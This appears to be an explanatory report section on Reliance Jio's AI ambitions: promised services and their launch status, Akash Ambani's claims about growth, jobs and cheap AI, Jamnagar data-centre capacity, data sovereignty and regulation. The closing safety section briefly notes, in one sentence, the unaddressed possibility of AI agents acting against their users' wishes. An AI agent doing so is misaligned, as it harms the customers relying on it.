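Ambani's list in June 2026 also included five services for everyday life and work, all designed for use in 22 Indian languages. JioBharatIQ is meant to be a general companion for every Indian. AI Vyapar ("vyapar" is Hindi for trade) is for shopkeepers and small businesses, JioHealthIQ is for families' health, and JioLearnIQ is for students. JioKrishiIQ would help farmers with decisions on crops, weather and income. Ambani described each service in one sentence and did not give any launch dates.

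Four of the five date from August 2024, when Mukesh Ambani told shareholders about AI for farming, education, healthcare and small business. He already called the small-business service AI Vyapar. Almost two years later, the plans had product names but still no public timetable.

The health promise has sensibly become more modest. In 2024 Mukesh Ambani spoke of "AI Doctors" that would improve diagnosis and treatment and be available around the clock. Akash Ambani says JioHealthIQ will bring "intelligent healthcare support" closer to families. That could mean anything from booking an appointment to interpreting a scan, and interpreting a scan needs far more testing. Farming advice also needs local testing, since a wrong answer about when to sow can cost a family much of its yearly income.

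### Promises and launches

In the table, "unconfirmed" means there is no firm evidence of a public launch. Jio may have started some of these services quietly or with a small group of customers.

| Service | Presented | Promised launch | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JioBrain | February 2024 | For outside businesses "in the coming quarters", said in February 2025 | Used inside Jio; outside customers unconfirmed |
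| Jio Phonecall AI | August 2024 | No date | Unconfirmed; apparently replaced by Call Agent |
| Jio AI Cloud | August 2024 | Diwali 2024 | Launched; over 40 million users by August 2025 |
| New AI features in Jio AI Cloud | August 2025 | Very soon | Unconfirmed |
| JioPC | August 2025 | Presented as ready to use | Ambani described it as in service in June 2026 |
| JioFrames | August 2025 | No date | Unconfirmed; on display in February 2026 |
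| Jio Call Agent | June 2026 | By the end of 2026 | No reported launch |
| MyJio agent | June 2026 | No date | Unconfirmed |
| Jio TeleFrame | June 2026 | No date | Unconfirmed |
| AI Vyapar | August 2024 and June 2026 | No date | Unconfirmed |
| JioBharatIQ, JioHealthIQ, JioLearnIQ and JioKrishiIQ | June 2026 | No date | Unconfirmed |

Jio gave no release dates for most of these services, so they cannot be called late. The ones that customers are known to have received are also easier to build. Online storage and rented computers are familiar products, and so is Hello Jio, the voice assistant on Jio's set-top boxes, which had already received a generative AI upgrade when Ambani showed it in 2024. An agent that listens to phone calls in every Indian language and spends money on users' behalf is much harder to build.

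Call Agent has the clearest deadline. Ambani promised it to Jio's "500-million-plus family" before the end of 2026, and by early December less than four weeks remained. Jio could still meet the date with a trial in a few cities or languages, but that would fall well short of what he described.

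## Ambani's arguments on growth, jobs and the cost of AI

### AI and 10% growth

Ambani made his fullest public case for AI in India on 28 February 2025, in an interview at Mumbai Tech Week. Harsh Jain, chief executive of the fantasy-sports company Dream11, asked whether India was a technology laggard. Ambani disagreed, pointing out that Indians now use more mobile data per person than anyone else. He called AI "the engine that will empower India to grow at 10%" or more for the foreseeable future. The transcript comes from *‘Firmly of the belief that AI will transform jobs’, says Akash Ambani* (2025) in Firstpost, which belongs to the Reliance group. But The Tribune's *AI will drive India's double-digit growth, says Akash Ambani* (2025) has the same main quotations from a news agency.

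Ambani said India needs infrastructure, research and talent to lead in AI. For infrastructure, he pointed to the gigawatt data centre that Reliance was building in Jamnagar, Gujarat, where it has its largest refinery. On research, he mostly praised the government's AI mission. On talent, he said Jio's AI team had more than 1,000 people, but did not say how many of them develop models and how many write network software.

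The 10% growth figure is the boldest part of Ambani's argument. India's economy grew 6.5% in the year to March 2025, according to a government estimate that May. Jain had mentioned a national income of $10,000 per person, and India is at roughly $2,700. If the population grows 0.9% a year, India would reach $10,000 in about 15 years with 10% growth and about 24 years with 6.5%. Ambani did not explain how AI would raise growth from 6.5% to 10%. It is hard to credit AI with much of the 8.2% growth in the quarter to September 2025, because consumer spending and manufacturing were both strong.

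More than two-fifths of Indian workers are in farming, which makes quick gains from AI less likely. An AI assistant can help a programmer produce more the same day, but a farmer who gets better sowing advice still needs water, seed and a buyer to benefit from it.

Ambani seemed aware of this when Jain asked about education. He described five layers that technology has to provide, in order: connectivity, computing power (both in data centres and close to the user), affordable devices, teaching material and, finally, intelligence, meaning AI. He said that even with all five, technology could not fix education without schools and other institutions. He thought the same approach would work for farming and healthcare.

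That is a sensible account of why a good chatbot alone won't teach a village child to read. But Ambani treated the first layer as nearly finished, saying that all of India's 1.5 million schools had connectivity. The education ministry's survey for 2024–25 found internet access in 63.5% of schools. He may have meant only that a mobile signal reaches every school.

### Will AI replace jobs?

Ambani told Jain that AI "will transform jobs and won't replace jobs". He compared it to the internet, which created online shopping, financial technology and a living for people who make videos. He said Jio's engineers used to search several systems to find a network fault, but software now detects the pattern, often before customers notice anything, and the engineers spend their time on the repair.

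AI can transform a job and still reduce the number of people doing it. Suppose a call centre has 100 employees and AI takes over 60% of the calls. The remaining work is harder and perhaps more interesting, but the company needs only 40 people to do it. Keeping all 100 would require two and a half times as many calls. Ambani said customer care was one of the functions Jio was reimagining with AI.

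India's IT services industry is an obvious test of the claim. It employed about 5.8 million people in early 2025 and earns much of its income by billing foreign clients for programmers' time, which AI can reduce. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, the largest company in the industry, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI productivity was the reason. The industry as a whole had added 126,000 jobs in the year to March 2025, according to the trade association NASSCOM.

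Hiring appears to have suffered more than employment. The World Bank reported in October 2025 that job advertisements in South Asia for the occupations AI can most easily take over had fallen by about 20% relative to other occupations. A company that never dismisses anyone can still stop recruiting graduates, and Ambani's argument doesn't cover that case. Coding agents have also become much better since then, so the 2025 figures probably understate the pressure on junior programmers.

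Ambani could still be right in the long run. New industries did follow the internet, and few people predicted them. But someone who loses a call-centre job in Pune may not get one of the new jobs, and Ambani offered no plan for the years in between beyond giving people better tools.

### The promise of cheap AI

At the June 2026 shareholder meeting, Ambani promised that Reliance Intelligence would make AI "dramatically more affordable for every Indian" by the end of the decade, as Jio had done with mobile data. He did not name a starting price or a target. Outlook Business led its report with the promise.

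The precedent is Jio's launch in September 2016 with free calls and several months of free data, which competitors had to follow. Indian data prices fell 95% between 2016 and 2019, according to the brokerage Bernstein. By October 2024 Mukesh Ambani was putting Jio's price at 15 US cents a gigabyte, according to a headline on TelecomTalk. Jio now gives away a Google AI plan with a list price of ₹1,950 a month. A 95% cut would bring that price down to about ₹98.

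Some of what worked for Jio in telecom should also work in AI. Reliance can afford years of losses, and Jio already has the customers. A data centre, like a phone network, costs nearly the same to run whether it is busy or idle, so the cost per answer falls as more people use it. Ambani also wants to run AI at the network edge so that it works on simple devices like the ₹999 (about $10) JioBharat phone, which could not run a good model itself.

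Once Jio had built its network, carrying another gigabyte cost very little until its masts reached capacity. But every AI answer takes time on a chip, and chips age quickly. Reliance buys them from Nvidia in dollars, as its competitors do, and it is a much smaller customer than Google or Meta. It also depends on other companies' models. Google sets the price of Gemini, and Meta's licence for Llama requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, a threshold Jio is not very far below.

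Reliance also faces different competition than in 2016, when Indian operators charged high prices that a newcomer could undercut. Today anyone with a smartphone can use ChatGPT or Gemini free, within limits. Airtel, Jio's main competitor, offered its customers a free year of the AI search service Perplexity Pro in July 2025, and OpenAI made its ChatGPT Go plan free for a year in India that November. Reliance would find it hard to undercut these offers on price, but it could still make a difference with higher limits, voice services for people who don't read easily, or cheap computing for Indian start-ups.

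AI of a given quality has been getting cheaper worldwide. If it costs Indians a tenth as much in 2030, Ambani will be able to say the promise came true even if Reliance had nothing to do with it. A fairer test would compare Reliance's prices with what Google, OpenAI and others charge in India at the time.

In the same speech, Ambani also told shareholders that services such as premium 5G and "AI-bundled services" would make Jio's average revenue per user "grow significantly", according to Reliance Industries. Revenue per user can rise while AI gets cheaper if people use much more of it, or if Jio puts AI into a more expensive phone plan. Telecom shows that low prices may not last. Bernstein's period ends in 2019, and Jio and its competitors raised their tariffs that December and again in 2021 and 2024.

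### The Jamnagar data centre

Ambani called the scarcity and high cost of computing power the biggest hurdle for AI in India. Reliance Intelligence plans to address this with its Jamnagar site, where he promised the first 120 megawatts by the end of 2026, 12% of the gigawatt he had described in Mumbai. He said the company was already bringing the first 75,000 H100-equivalents online, using Nvidia's GB300 chips. The 200,000 figure is for when all 120 megawatts are running, and he gave no date for reaching it.

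Dividing 120 megawatts by 200,000 gives 600 watts for each H100-equivalent. Nvidia rates the usual server version of the H100 at up to 700 watts, and a complete server with eight of them at about 10 kilowatts, or nearly 1,300 watts per chip. So 200,000 actual H100s would need more than 250 megawatts before cooling. Ambani's figure therefore measures computing output, though a listener could easily mistake it for the number of chips.

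The site's power capacity gives a rough estimate of the actual number of chips. GB300 chips come in racks of 72, and each rack draws around 140 kilowatts. If all 120 megawatts went to the racks, the site could run about 62,000 chips. If a fifth went to cooling and other equipment, it could run about 49,000. Each chip would then count as three or four H100s. That ratio is believable because a GB300 reads its memory about 2.4 times as fast as an H100 and does the simplest kinds of arithmetic several times faster. At the same ratio, the first fleet would have about 19,000 to 23,000 chips.

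The full site looks large enough to provide Ambani's "AI for everyone" for ordinary text. If each H100-equivalent writes 1,000 tokens a second across all the people it is serving, which is reasonable for a medium-sized model, the site could write 17 trillion tokens a day. Jio's 524 million customers would use about 2 trillion if each asked ten questions a day and got answers of 400 tokens. Even at an evening peak of three times the average, they would use little more than a third of the site's capacity. Phone-call agents, video and the largest models need far more computing.

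Ambani said that Reliance's own solar farms in Kutch would supply all the power. Panels produce nothing at night, so the company needs a lot of batteries or has to sell surplus power by day and buy power at night. Cheap solar power would lower the price of AI only slightly, because chips cost much more than electricity. Running 120 megawatts all year at ₹5 a kilowatt-hour would cost about $55 million. If a rack costs $3.5 million, a common estimate, the chips would cost between $2.4 billion and $3 billion, or around $500–600 million a year if they last five years. Free electricity would therefore cut the combined bill by about a tenth.

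The site would still matter for India. GSMA Intelligence's *From 2G to 5G*, written in October 2025, puts the country's data-centre capacity at under 5 gigawatts, compared with 32 in China.

### Indian data and the meaning of "sovereign"

Ambani had asked the government for help with such projects in October 2024, at the India Mobile Congress, the telecom industry's annual event in New Delhi. In his speech, published as *Address by RJIL Chairman Sh Akash Ambani at India Mobile Congress 2024* (2024), he suggested to Prime Minister Narendra Modi that India urgently adopt AI with as much self-reliance as possible. He also wanted the government to speed up work on its 2020 draft data-centre policy and give Indian companies incentives to build AI data centres, including help with the cost of power. "Indian data should remain in Indian Data Centres," he said, a line Chakraborty (2024) used in the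 headline of a report on the speech.

There are decent reasons to keep data in India. Indian courts can more easily enforce orders on a computer in Gujarat than on one in Virginia, and answers travel a shorter distance. But a rule that keeps data in India guarantees customers to whoever owns the data centres there, and Reliance announced an AI infrastructure partnership with Nvidia later the same month. Users might pay more if the rule shut out cheaper foreign computers. India's 2023 privacy law is less strict than Ambani wanted. It generally lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts a particular country.

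Jio offers Gemini to its customers, but Ambani did not tell shareholders whether customers' prompts stay in India when Google processes them.

By June 2026 Ambani was calling Jamnagar "India's sovereign AI backbone". An Indian company will own the site, which will be in India and run on Indian power. This protects customers from some dangers. For example, a foreign cloud company could not cut them off, and a hospital could run a downloaded copy of Llama there without sending patients' records to Meta.

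In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips India could import. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before it took effect. If the US later restricted chip exports, the machines already in Jamnagar would keep working, but Reliance could have trouble replacing them or expanding the site. As for the American models, Google can change or withdraw Gemini, but a downloaded model like Llama keeps working even if its maker stops supporting it.

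Jio uses "sovereign" much more strictly for satellites. It presented a plan for about 1,600 satellites as "sovereign satellite connectivity" at the India Mobile Congress in October 2026. According to Prokerala's *IMC 2026* (2026), this meant keeping everything in India, from design and engineering to launch and operations. Jamnagar would not meet that standard. Its Indian owner and location are useful, but they fall far short of the "AI self-sufficiency" that Mukesh Ambani called a national mission in June.

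### Is Jio a technology company?

In interviews before the October 2026 share offering, Ambani argued that Jio is more than a phone company. "There is no either-or at Jio: the network is our technology," he told the news agency PTI. The headline of Amar Ujala's *'जियो दूरसंचार कंपनी नहीं, तकनीक दिग्गज'* (2026) means "Jio is not a telecom company but a technology giant". In Dainik Jagran's *Exclusive Interview* (2026), Ambani said that India should export the kind of technology it used to import, and that Jio competes on its own intellectual property as well as on cost and talent.

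This argument is strong for 5G, since Jio runs a national network on its own technology and wants to operate the same system for phone companies abroad. It is weaker for AI, because the best-known models Jio offers belong to someone else.

Jio Platforms still gets most of its revenue from its telecom operator, which brought in 87.74% of the total in the year to March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Jio IPO Opens as Telecom Unit Contributes 87.74% of Fiscal 2026 Revenue* (2026). The article adds that the prospectus gives no revenue for individual digital products. The other 12% covers much more than AI and cloud, and the operator may also sell some digital services itself, so outsiders cannot work out AI's share. That share is probably small, and it excludes whatever Reliance Intelligence earns.

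Twimbit's *jio a telco or a platform* describes Jio as "priced like a platform, but reporting like a telco". The consultancy compares Jio with companies such as Microsoft. Microsoft's shares became much more expensive relative to its profits as its cloud business grew, and investors could follow that growth because the company published separate figures for it.

The opportunities Ambani described to PTI were also largely about connectivity. Free Press Journal reports that he said 260 million Indians still use 2G and only about 21% of households have fixed broadband. He also said that fewer than 3% of India's 79 million small businesses have adopted digital services, and this is where AI could bring in new revenue. *Akash Ambani Vows to Elevate Jio After Blockbuster IPO* (Malik, 2026) reports that at the listing ceremony he spoke of a future digital society in which connectivity, computing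 and intelligence work together, and these are the areas where Jio wants to earn its revenue.

### Safety and regulation

Ambani has said little about the risks of AI in his main speeches. In June 2026 he told shareholders that AI must be "trusted to rely on" and that Call Agent would join calls only with consent. He also listed "India-first governance" among what India would contribute to partnerships with foreign companies, but did not explain the phrase. It could mean following Indian law, keeping control of data in Indian hands, or having Indian managers make the decisions.

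In that speech and the ones in Mumbai and New Delhi, Ambani did not propose testing models before release, reporting accidents or compensating people whom an AI system harms. He also did not discuss fraud with cloned voices or the possibility of AI agents acting against their users' wishes. When Jain suggested in Mumbai that the government's role was to enable and that private companies had to push innovation forward, Ambani answered "Absolutely, absolutely." He instead stressed the danger of moving too slowly, and said that companies that fail to embrace AI have a very bleak future.

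This is fairly normal for a telecom executive speaking on stage, and the Indian government has not demanded much more. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. But Jio plans to put AI agents into phone calls, homes and payments for hundreds of millions of people, many of whom have never used AI. Ambani has yet to explain who would be responsible if an agent harmed a customer.
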